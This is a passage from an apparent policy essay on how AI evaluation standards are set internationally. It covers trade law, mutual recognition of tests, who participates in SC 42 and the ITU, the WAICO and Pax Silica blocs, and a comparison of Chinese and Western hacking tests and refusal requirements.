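A robot with a model inside is clearly a product. A company that sends questions to a model on a server in California looks much more like the buyer of a service. Downloaded model weights fall in between. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers can debate whether trade law applies to AI, but they assume it does.

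If a model is a service, a different WTO agreement applies. Its rules on standards are weaker, and many of them depend on what each country has promised to open to foreign suppliers. But it defines the relevant international organisations in almost the same way, as bodies whose membership is open to at least all WTO members. Classifying AI as a service would therefore weaken the duty to use international standards, but the G7 still would not qualify as an international body.

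Trager and colleagues note that the main trade treaties also let a country take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. Small coalitions care most about testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A government could probably use the security exceptions to defend making such tests compulsory, even if it ignored every international standard. Trade law therefore constrains governments less on these tests than on others.

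Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. After that, a government that lost before a panel could leave the case undecided by appealing. Trade law still gives officials a reason to prefer SC 42's standards, but it is unlikely to stop a large country that wants to use different ones.

### Whether later adoption cures the problem

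Supporters of starting small would reply that a G7 text becomes international once SC 42 adopts it. The ruling gives them good support, because the judges wrote that a standard's "international" character comes mainly from the body that approves it. If SC 42 approves the text, its status should depend much more on whether SC 42 is open than on where the first draft came from.

A complaining country could answer that a closed group did most of the writing. The 2000 principles require openness at every stage and "meaningful opportunities to contribute". A delegation that could only accept or reject a finished text might say it had neither. The tuna case didn't settle this, because no open body had adopted the dolphin programme's definition.

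The route a standard takes through SC 42 would probably decide the matter. NIST plans to submit its Zero Drafts to the ordinary process, which should fix the defect because any delegation can propose changes. The fast route for adopting an outside document is riskier because members vote on a text they can barely change. Governments that want to write a standard into law therefore have a legal reason to choose the slower route.

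### Proposals to accept each other's tests

In the essay collection *G7 France: The Évian Summit* (2026), Kenddrick Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola propose that G7 members accept each other's assessments of high-risk AI agents before release, particularly agents for cyber defence and military decisions. They also want a shared system for reporting incidents. They see recognition as a way to limit the damage from incompatible national rules while governments are far from agreeing on common ones.

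Chan, Alden and Bjola acknowledge that no agreed international standards exist for testing agents before release, so G7 members would be accepting each other's results without knowing whether they meant the same thing. Governments sometimes recognise each other's rules before making them identical, but usually for products whose risks they understand well.

Recognizing test results across countries could let through a model that should be held back if the developer can choose which result to submit. Suppose seven institutes test a model for hacking ability, and governments want to hold back any model that scores above 60. Each institute's result varies independently around the model's true score with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a true score of 65 should be held back, but any single institute has about a 16 percent chance of scoring it below 60. If the developer can try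 all seven and submit the lowest score for recognition everywhere, its chance of getting the model through rises to about 70 percent (1 − 0.84^7).

Refusing to recognise foreign tests leads to the opposite mistake. A model with a true score of 55 should pass, but if it has to pass a separate test at each of the seven institutes, it has about a 70 percent chance of failing at least one.

Both problems shrink if the institutes average their results. The standard deviation of the average is 5/√7, or about 1.9 points, and the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 0.4 percent for either model. Averaging the results of only three institutes would lower it to about 4 percent. These figures assume that the institutes' errors are independent, which is optimistic if they all use the same faulty tasks. Repeated testing would also cost more than a single test, but the expense seems worthwhile for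 the few models near a dangerous threshold.

Governments could prevent most test shopping more easily by requiring developers to disclose every official test, including those that went badly. They would also need a way to withdraw recognition in an emergency. Trager and colleagues describe a similar case in aviation. Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh airport in 2015 after a Russian-bound plane crashed in the Sinai desert, although Britain and Egypt belonged to the same international safety system.

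A G7 agreement would also need the European Commission. France, Germany and Italy couldn't promise on their own to accept American tests of general-purpose models under the AI Act, because the Commission has exclusive power to supervise those models.

The G7 hasn't gone nearly this far. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* mentions only planned talks on comparing risk assessment frameworks. After those talks, members could next agree to trust each other's testers. Japan's institute could then run a test to British specifications so that Britain's institute wouldn't have to. Each government would still decide what to do about the score.

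### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose assessing governments instead, which would avoid many of these arguments about individual tests. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards for national regulation and certify the countries that adopt and enforce them. A certified country's own regulator would license and monitor its AI companies.

Under the proposal, that regulator would, for example, license the development of any model trained with more than about 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It would also license large AI companies, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country without enough specialists could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

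Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to get certified. Certified countries would then enforce the restrictions unless they took deliberate action to stop.

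The model comes from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. For example, a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries whose oversight it judges inadequate. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew enormously. Aircraft also improved a great deal over those 75 years, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

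Under certification by country, national regulators would keep the details of frontier AI models and dangerous tests in their own countries, and the international organisation would mainly check whether the regulators did their jobs. Developers and their governments might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors in their laboratories. But to assess a regulator, an auditor would eventually have to look at some of its tests, and would need a common method for judging them.

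The import ban is harder to defend. When Trager and colleagues published the idea in 2023, it was easier to imagine tracing which goods contained AI from a particular country. Today an engineer in a certified country might design a car part with help from an open model downloaded from an uncertified country. Customs officers would have no practical way to tell this from the part. A ban on selling the models would be much easier to enforce, though it would still miss private downloads.

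The ban might also need to pass a "necessity test" at the WTO, which considers how important the aim is, how much the measure helps, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would work. Trager and colleagues think a well-designed ban would probably pass, partly because it would follow internationally agreed standards. But they suggest starting with a small group if wider agreement takes too long. If that group admitted members only by invitation, it could not rely on its rules being international standards, and excluded countries would have a much stronger complaint.

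Whether the group could realistically enforce the ban would also depend on which countries joined. If the United States stayed out, members would have to either exempt American models or give them up, and few governments would give them up.

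## Who has a say in each kind of body

A government that relies on a foreign test also relies on the tester's choices about which dangers, languages and users matter. Critics of small coalitions call this illegitimate, meaning that governments outside the coalition have no say in those choices. Supporters use the word to describe the quality of the test, so they consider a good test legitimate whoever wrote it.

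The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated two meanings of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A rule has input legitimacy when people have a reason to accept it because they, or representatives they chose, helped make it. It has output legitimacy when the reason is that it solves a problem they share. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, whose citizens had too little sense of common identity to readily accept being outvoted by one another. He thought good results could partly make up for this, but only for a limited range of decisions. Results are much less persuasive when a decision leaves clear losers than when nearly everyone gains.

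In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of American and European companies to study private standard-setters. Countries have equal formal rights in ISO and IEC, but Büthe and Mattli found that influence went to those who heard about a draft early and presented a united position. European companies had more influence than American ones over product standards, because Europe's national bodies passed information up and down efficiently while dozens of American organisations competed with each other. The Americans had the advantage in accounting standards because they had a single dominant standard-setter at home and the Europeans did not.

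So equal rights did not produce equal influence even among rich countries that could all afford to attend.

### The 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, counted the countries that belonged to seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the ministers' declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the Western group.

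That only seven countries belonged to all the initiatives means very little, because one initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The 118 countries that belonged to none are much harder to dismiss, because a country needed to join only one initiative to be left out of that count. But none of the seven documents is a test method, so these figures measure participation in general talks about AI. Participation in setting evaluation standards might be broader or narrower.

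Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, replied to a leaked draft of the UN report. Kerry argued that G7 members went first because AI had advanced furthest there, and that small groups had achieved more than 193 countries could. Besides this claim about output, Kerry made one about input, naming 19 countries of the Global South, from Brazil to Laos, that took part in the OECD's work, the Hiroshima Friends Group or similar efforts.

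Taking part in this way can mean very little. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object to inviting poorer countries to the sidelines of a meeting or asking them to sign a finished text. They want these countries to help start the work. Even early involvement doesn't guarantee support. By their account, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none had signed it by July 2025.

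The UN count stops in May 2024. Since then, the Friends Group has grown from 53 to 66 members, and the UN has held a dialogue for all its members. If a new count included both, far fewer than 118 countries would be left out of every initiative, although few of the newly included countries would have gained a vote on any text.

### Members, delegates and editors in SC 42

SC 42 gives its members a vote, and its membership has grown quickly. It had 31 voting members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, and 49 voting members and 26 observers according to the 2025 business plan. Of the 41 voting countries on a membership list from between those dates, 28 were high-income countries, 20 of them in Europe. Five were African: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe.

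Under the current rules, the 28 high-income countries on that list would have had just enough votes for a two-thirds majority of the 41 members. The other 13 could still have blocked any draft by voting together, because a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, which would have meant 11 votes. But each vote against would have needed technical comments to count. Writing those takes people who have read and understood the draft, and poorer countries send very few such people.

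The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) gives 2024 figures for ISO and IEC committees on all subjects. The last column divides the third by the second, and is only a rough guide because the delegate figures leave out the IEC.

| Income group | Committees per national body | Delegates sent per national body | Delegates per committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lower-middle | 41 | 14 | 0.3 |
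| Upper-middle | 125 | 65 | 0.5 |
| High | 228 | 525 | 2.3 |

The average high-income body belongs to about 11 times as many committees as the average low-income one but sends 58 times as many delegates, so membership figures leave out most of the gap. The real gap may be wider still, since only 116 of ISO's 173 members answered the survey (World Bank, 2025), and the bodies with the fewest staff were probably the least likely to reply.

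SC 42 has a similar problem. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries would attend the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. The committee has 75 members, so about half may have sent nobody.

People from high-income countries also held 15 of the 17 positions that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists in SC 42 and its joint groups. The other two were held by the Chinese head of one working group and a South African who represented another ISO committee. The chair and the committee manager were both American. Editors also have influence, because they write the text and propose answers to comments. In October 2020, British experts edited four of the 11 projects listed, German and French experts edited two each, and Indian, Japanese and Chinese experts edited one each.

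This can happen without any plot by rich countries, because companies, universities and governments pay for most experts' time, and a company is more willing to pay if it sells the product in question. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* shows how hard it is to keep unpaid experts involved. The first four people on it are an academic, someone acting in a personal capacity and two staff members of the non-profit Wadhwani AI. The two from Wadhwani AI had offered to work on a standard but then stopped responding, and one of them had left the organisation. India has a very large software industry, so a lack of money alone can't explain this.

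China is much better organised. When SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, SESEC reported more than 100 delegates, including 29 Chinese experts from industry, universities and research institutes. A vice president of the country's electronics standards institute led the Chinese delegation, which secured a new group on brain-inspired computing under a Chinese convenor. The host always has an advantage, but Büthe and Mattli also found this kind of coordination effective. African countries often lack it. Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, lists weak coordination between governments, companies and civil society as an obstacle, alongside the cost of attending meetings.

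Cost is the easier problem to fix. ISO pays for some delegates from developing countries to attend meetings, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), and online meetings have made travel less important. Other schemes pair a rich country's standards body with a poorer country's. These measures should bring in more delegates, but a sponsored official at one meeting won't have the influence of an engineer whose employer pays for three years of work on a draft.

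### Companies, civil society and the price of a standard

Counting countries also doesn't show who speaks for them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, examined the European committee writing standards for the AI Act in *Bias Baked In* (2025). More than half of the roughly 140 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and about one in ten came from civil society. Companies know how their systems work, so a committee without them would write worse standards. But they also have to pay for the testing a standard requires, which gives them a reason to prefer less of it.

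ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law among SC 42's liaison organisations. They can join discussions and comment on drafts, but only countries vote. Government AI institutes have no direct seat either. Each country has one representative body, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that an institute has to advise that body or get one of its own experts nominated. The people who run frontier tests for a government may therefore have no part in writing their country's comments on a testing standard.

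People outside these organisations will find SC 42 harder to follow than some much smaller groups. Its working documents require an account, and most finished ISO/IEC standards cost money, often more than 100 Swiss francs. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terms free, which would help students and small companies but would not change the price of the other standards. The Network publishes its guidance free of charge, and NIST accepts comments on its drafts by email from anyone. A researcher in Peru can therefore criticise an American draft more easily than one from SC 42, even though Peru has the right to vote there.

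### China's lead at the ITU

In ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025), Seizo Onoe, the agency's head of standardisation, promises that "all participants' voices are heard" and that decisions are made by consensus. This doesn't help countries that don't participate, because silence counts as agreement under the ITU's quick approval process.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has used this opening well. It already led the work on the ITU's test system for foundation models, and in July 2026 it launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which asks organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing skills (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The ITU is still adding to the series. Its *Requirements and framework for evaluation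 of multimodal foundation models* (2026), published in June, covers models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

Whoever runs a shared test system will make many small decisions that no Recommendation settles, such as which tasks to retire and how to grade an evasive answer. If CAICT makes those decisions, Chinese developers could gain the advantage that Arthur Mensch feared American companies would get from owning the standards.

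The rules did not keep American officials out. Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, found a very large Chinese delegation at the ITU's July summit in Geneva, but no Trump administration officials and no leaders of American frontier labs. Microsoft, Google and Meta were still well represented, and the White House sent an adviser to speak at the UN dialogue in the same building that week. According to Stokel-Walker, the French and South Korean governments joined Huawei, China Mobile and the French company Thales in backing a new ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents.

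Chinese leadership doesn't make a standard bad. Capelouto notes that Beijing led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers then supported. Chinese companies also helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries adopted. That case is more troubling because the people under surveillance had much less say than the suppliers.

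### A commission without civil society

Universal bodies can also set up small committees of invited members. On 2 July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company ZTE. The American and Chinese governments are not members.

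No one from civil society or academia is included either. An open letter to the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, objected that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups are often "quickest to hear the voices of those who are affected".

The Commission can't write rules, and its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so its membership will have little direct effect on evaluation standards. But it does show that a body open to all countries may not be open to all kinds of people. Togo, which would never get a seat at the G7, has one on the Commission alongside Nvidia, but no Togolese consumer group does.

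The consultations before the UN dialogue give some reason to doubt one possible defence of the Commission, that governments already represent their citizens. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Civil society organisations aren't elected, so their ranking may be no closer to what the public wants, but governments clearly weren't expressing the same priorities.

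Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states keep control of the agenda, negotiation and implementation in international AI talks, even when civil society and other groups take part. This argument fits the UN and the ITU better than SC 42, where many national bodies are private organisations and companies do much of the drafting.

### Kenya's seat in the Network

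The Network has nine rich members and Kenya. Kenya's seat adds little input legitimacy for Africa, because the other members didn't ask African countries to choose a representative and Kenya has no duty to consult Tanzania before it agrees to a text. France also invited Kenya to the Évian summit, along with Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea. Small groups that want an African member can easily keep inviting the same country.

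The seat does more to improve the quality of the tests. Tens of millions of Kiswahili speakers in Tanzania and elsewhere benefit if a developer fixes problems found in the Kiswahili tests, even though their governments had no say. One seat among ten may also be worth more than one vote among 49, because the other nine members can't easily ignore an objection.

As long as other institutes run the models, Kenya can influence the questions much more than the answers. Running one exercise in Nairobi, with Kiswahili speakers in charge of the grading, would increase Kenya's influence more than adding a second African member on the same terms.

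### The right to come back

Open membership clearly doesn't mean equal influence, but its defenders can argue that it lets countries join and take part without other members' approval, which a small coalition doesn't. If the United States wants more influence over the ITU's next benchmark, it can send thirty engineers to the next meeting without asking China's permission. SC 42 gained 18 voting members in about five years, and none of them needed an invitation. The Network still has the ten members it started with. A country outside it can read the guidance and write to the members, but it has no right to a seat.

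This is a good argument, and the judges in the tuna case relied on a similar idea of openness. Openness also gives those who are present a reason to behave, since many opponents may join the committee the next year if its leader abuses it.

However, the right to return is most useful to countries that can afford to use it. The United States stays away from the ITU largely by choice and could become influential there within a year or two. Togo has the same right but lacks the money to use it as effectively. Texts approved while a country is away also remain in force, and a returning country has to persuade others to reopen them. For poorer countries, a formal right without money for experts may be less useful than an invitation that comes with training and a share of the work.

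The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants those countries to be "enabled to participate substantively" in setting AI standards and evaluation frameworks, which goes beyond being allowed to take part (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026).

### Where participation matters most

Broad participation takes considerable resources, so standards bodies should use it where it changes the standard most. It changes statistical methods very little, because a wrong formula harms every user, in Nairobi as much as in London. Ten competent institutes can write this part if they publish it for free and respond to outside criticism. Since nobody loses from a correct calculation, what Scharpf calls output legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the results, is nearly enough here.

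For choices about which languages and harms to test, participation improves the results, because people who know the local languages and frauds write better tests. Countries can participate without a vote. A country with no seat on any body could contribute fifty tasks in its own language, as long as someone had to consider them and explain any refusal.

Standards for the competence of testers need close scrutiny because they determine who can earn money from testing. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001, their certifiers, and the bodies that accredit those certifiers are almost all in the Global North. India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt. A standard that required years of experience or an expensive laboratory could preserve this pattern for a long time, even if every country had voted for it.

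Participation matters most in setting thresholds. A low threshold delays useful models and a high one exposes people to attacks, and these harms fall on different countries. A government with weak cyber defences might reasonably want developers to hold back a model that the US government considers safe enough. A group of model-exporting countries would have an obvious interest in setting the threshold high.

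In its statement, the South Centre also asks for "interoperability, not uniformity", which suggests a way around the problem. Countries would share a method of measurement, and each would set its own threshold. This would suit a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a health ministry can keep an unsafe product out of its own hospitals. It works badly for models that can help with hacking. If Barbados set a strict threshold and the United States a loose one, a criminal in the United States could attack a bank in Barbados with a model that fails Barbados's threshold.

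## Whether coalitions harden into rival blocs

A country that has too little say in one body can ask for more or found another. China can afford to found its own, which Togo could hardly do. Critics of small coalitions worry that leaving China out will push it to build its own institutions. The two sides' evaluation standards would then diverge, and developers would have to satisfy both.

This is a claim about causes, and each step should leave evidence:

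1. **Exclusion.** A coalition keeps China out of something that it wanted to join or that it loses by missing.
2. **Reaction.** China founds a rival body afterwards, and does so because of the exclusion. It should have less interest in founding one when other governments include it.
3. **Divergence.** The two sides test for the same danger in incompatible ways. Separate documents aren't enough, since they could describe the same test.
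4. **Double burden.** Each side requires its own test and refuses the other's results, and the same developers sell in both markets.

By December 2026 there were clearly two groups of countries, but there was very little sign of two kinds of test.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, the founding members that signed the agreement included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil and South Africa also signed, but no major Western democracy did.

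Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

Under the agreement, WAICO should help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Neither this report nor Xinhua's account of the signing mentions evaluation standards. Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* (2026), a policy database entry, files the agreement under "Design and testing standards", but that is the database's own category.

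WAICO could still take up testing later. So far, China has put its most visible international work on evaluation into the ITU, which the United States also belongs to. A government that wanted a separate set of tests would probably have kept this work for its own organisation.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI agreements and bodies shortly before the signing. They added points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted points for emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the Network −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. In their view, WAICO would be the first standing organisation to anchor a second pole in AI governance.

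That index measures what founders emphasise in their texts, so it can't show whether the bodies' tests differ. Two bodies at opposite ends of the index could use the same hacking test. The index also treats safety as the opposite of development, although a government might want a great deal of both.

### Whether exclusion caused it

Li could not have proposed WAICO in response to Pax Silica, the US coalition on AI supply chains, because the United States launched it in December 2025, five months after his proposal. Nor could WAICO have been a response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which was published only days before Li spoke, leaving too little time to plan a new organisation.

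Older exclusions fit better. The United States sanctioned the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 and imposed broad controls on advanced chips in 2022, and the Network began without China in 2024. But most of these cut China off from technology, and only the Network concerns evaluation standards.

The events of autumn 2023 are the best evidence against the second step. In October China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Guey and colleagues expect WAICO to develop from a statement into an organisation. Two weeks later China attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration alongside the United States. Western governments were therefore including China in their project while it was already building its own.

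Political scientists call this "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states set up new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. A state can be dissatisfied with a body it belongs to, so an invitation to the Network might not have stopped WAICO.

### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. Tanner and colleagues count ten new partners at its June summit, including the European Union, Germany and Kazakhstan, which brought the total to 24. Italy joined in July. A looser statement on AI opportunity had 35 signatories, some outside Pax Silica.

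Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promised to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, from chipmaking tools to ports and power systems.

The State Department plans five working groups, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). They cover policies that promote innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security centres, and the security and resilience of technology. None covers model testing. The closest thing to certification is a planned system for checking the origin of chips and minerals, which the United States wants to try first in Panama's ports. None of these plans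 would stop a member from using a Chinese hacking test.

China objected to the coalition itself. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

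Pax Silica has become less tolerant of divided loyalties. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in January Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, rejected a "purity test" for members and said that anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends". By August the State Department had drafted a letter that amounted to such a test, addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) quotes the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Under the draft, countries could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own".

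Martina could not establish whether or when the United States would send the letter. The letter is still the clearest sign that coalitions are hardening into rival blocs, because American officials were trying to control what third countries could join as well as choosing their own partners.

The threat's effect on WAICO is hard to judge. Eight countries joined between the first signing and the end of July, two weeks before the draft leaked. Only one more had joined by early November. The threat may have deterred others, or the keenest countries may have signed first.

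### The June suspension and "trusted partners"

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and showed American allies that coalition membership did not guarantee access to American models. The following week, as the executives were asking the G7 for a US-led coalition, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models (The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026)).

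Under such a scheme, a country's access would depend on its relationship with Washington rather than on a test. If access required a secure laboratory and a common method for detecting misuse, Brazil could work towards meeting those conditions, but it can't do much to meet a condition that the US government may change after a quarrel over trade.

US domestic policy also separated access from evaluation. Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't directly mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role.

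Anthropic's Fable models are on sale again, but the suspension damaged the American offer. Participants in the policy dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about continued access. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) blamed a strategy of making access decisions "on the fly".

This suggests that blocs could also form without anyone excluding China. Countries that can't rely on American models start using Chinese ones, which they can download and keep. They then have a reason to care about Chinese tests of those models. But Chinese supply may not be dependable either, since Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

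### Countries in both camps

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. China supplies other parts of its AI system. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups two months after the draft letter leaked.

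It was also the only country that did. Pax Silica had 24 member states besides the EU, and WAICO soon had 38 of the world's roughly 193 countries. If membership in the two were unrelated, about five countries would belong to both (24 × 38/193 ≈ 4.7). The small overlap suggests that countries were already sorting themselves into separate groups, although rich allies of the United States were never likely to join a Chinese organisation for developing countries.

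The camps overlap much more in bodies that deal with evaluation. China and the United States both vote in SC 42, and scientists from both countries sit on the UN panel. South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call for control of frontier models. There is little sign so far that these connections are weakening, as they should be if a split over supply chains automatically produced a split over testing.

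### China's own testers

China has no single institute like Britain's. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the Shanghai conference, describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies instead. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, links several of them.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most technically capable of the Chinese institutions. It runs OpenCompass, an evaluation system that covers hundreds of benchmarks and both Chinese and foreign models. It also trains large models, so its staff know how to examine a model's internal workings. In Beijing, an institute led by the researcher Zeng Yi has built a set of tests for frontier risks, and a Tsinghua University institute works on international evaluation standards.

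But the Shanghai laboratory is a developer, a state-supported research body and a possible evaluator of its competitors' models. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect what regulators approve. Western institutes also depend heavily on developers' permission to test models, but they don't build rival models.

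Chinese priorities differ too. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" there mainly meant security and control of information. Many developers treated it as a matter of compliance. Xi Jinping, however, spoke at the conference of a "loss of control" specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati writes that this is the first time he is known to have mentioned it, but doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase.

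### One danger, two countries' tests

Hacking is a good area for comparing the two sides' methods, because researchers on both sides have published tests for it. The Network used public hacking puzzles in its 2025 exercise. The same year, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *PACEbench*, in which an agent attacks software with known security flaws. The tasks come in four kinds: a single vulnerable machine, a vulnerable machine hidden among safe ones, a chain of machines to break into one after another, and machines behind security defences.

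The Shanghai test, *PACEbench*, is closer to a real attack, but both tests give an agent tools and a target, then check whether it gets in. A British tester could use *PACEbench* without learning a new evaluation method.

Chinese and American thresholds also look similar. The Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risks. American developers' safety frameworks also set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that the broad risk categories in the international AI safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese AI law.

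The difference is much larger in the Chinese government's requirements. TC260, the country's committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in 2024, and it became the basis of a national standard the next year. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and test the model on at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95 percent. A separate set of questions checks that it doesn't refuse harmless ones too often.

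| | The Network's hacking exercise | *PACEbench* | TC260's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model faces | Hacking puzzles | Vulnerable machines, some connected or defended | Written questions |
| What it has to do | Solve the puzzle | Break in | Refuse forbidden questions and answer harmless ones |
| Pass mark | None | None | At least 95 percent refusals on forbidden questions |
| Who uses it | Government institutes, by choice | Researchers, by choice | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public |

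TC260's 31 risk categories include threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under the document, companies should watch for malware, but it has no test of whether an agent can break into a network. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass.

Researchers' methods for evaluating AI hacking have not diverged, but governments require different things. The difference in requirements comes more from China's political system than from any coalition. Chinese regulators would want to control what chatbots tell the public about the Communist Party whether or not China belonged to the Network.

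This comparison can't show that the two sides would get the same scores, which is uncertain even within the Network.

### Who would have to satisfy both

The fourth step requires developers to sell in both markets, and fewer do than the worry implies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so they have no reason to take TC260's test. Chinese developers are more likely to face both sets of requirements because they earn a growing share of revenue abroad. A Chinese company with a frontier model could face China's content tests at home and the AI Act's duties in Europe.

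But these requirements address different dangers and would exist without rival blocs. Incompatible rules for hacking tests would do harm if China and the United States both made such tests compulsory, but neither does.

The burden may fall more on buyers. To choose between an American model and a Chinese one, Kazakhstan's government would need scores from the same test, run with the same settings.

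AI agents are the most likely subject of a real split. The Network plans to concentrate on agents next, and China's internet regulator issued an initiative on governing them in July, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised expected the two countries to diverge on standards for agents. Both sides are writing early documents and few methods are settled, so they could easily choose different ones, though for now they could also agree with little effort.

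### The talks between Washington and Beijing

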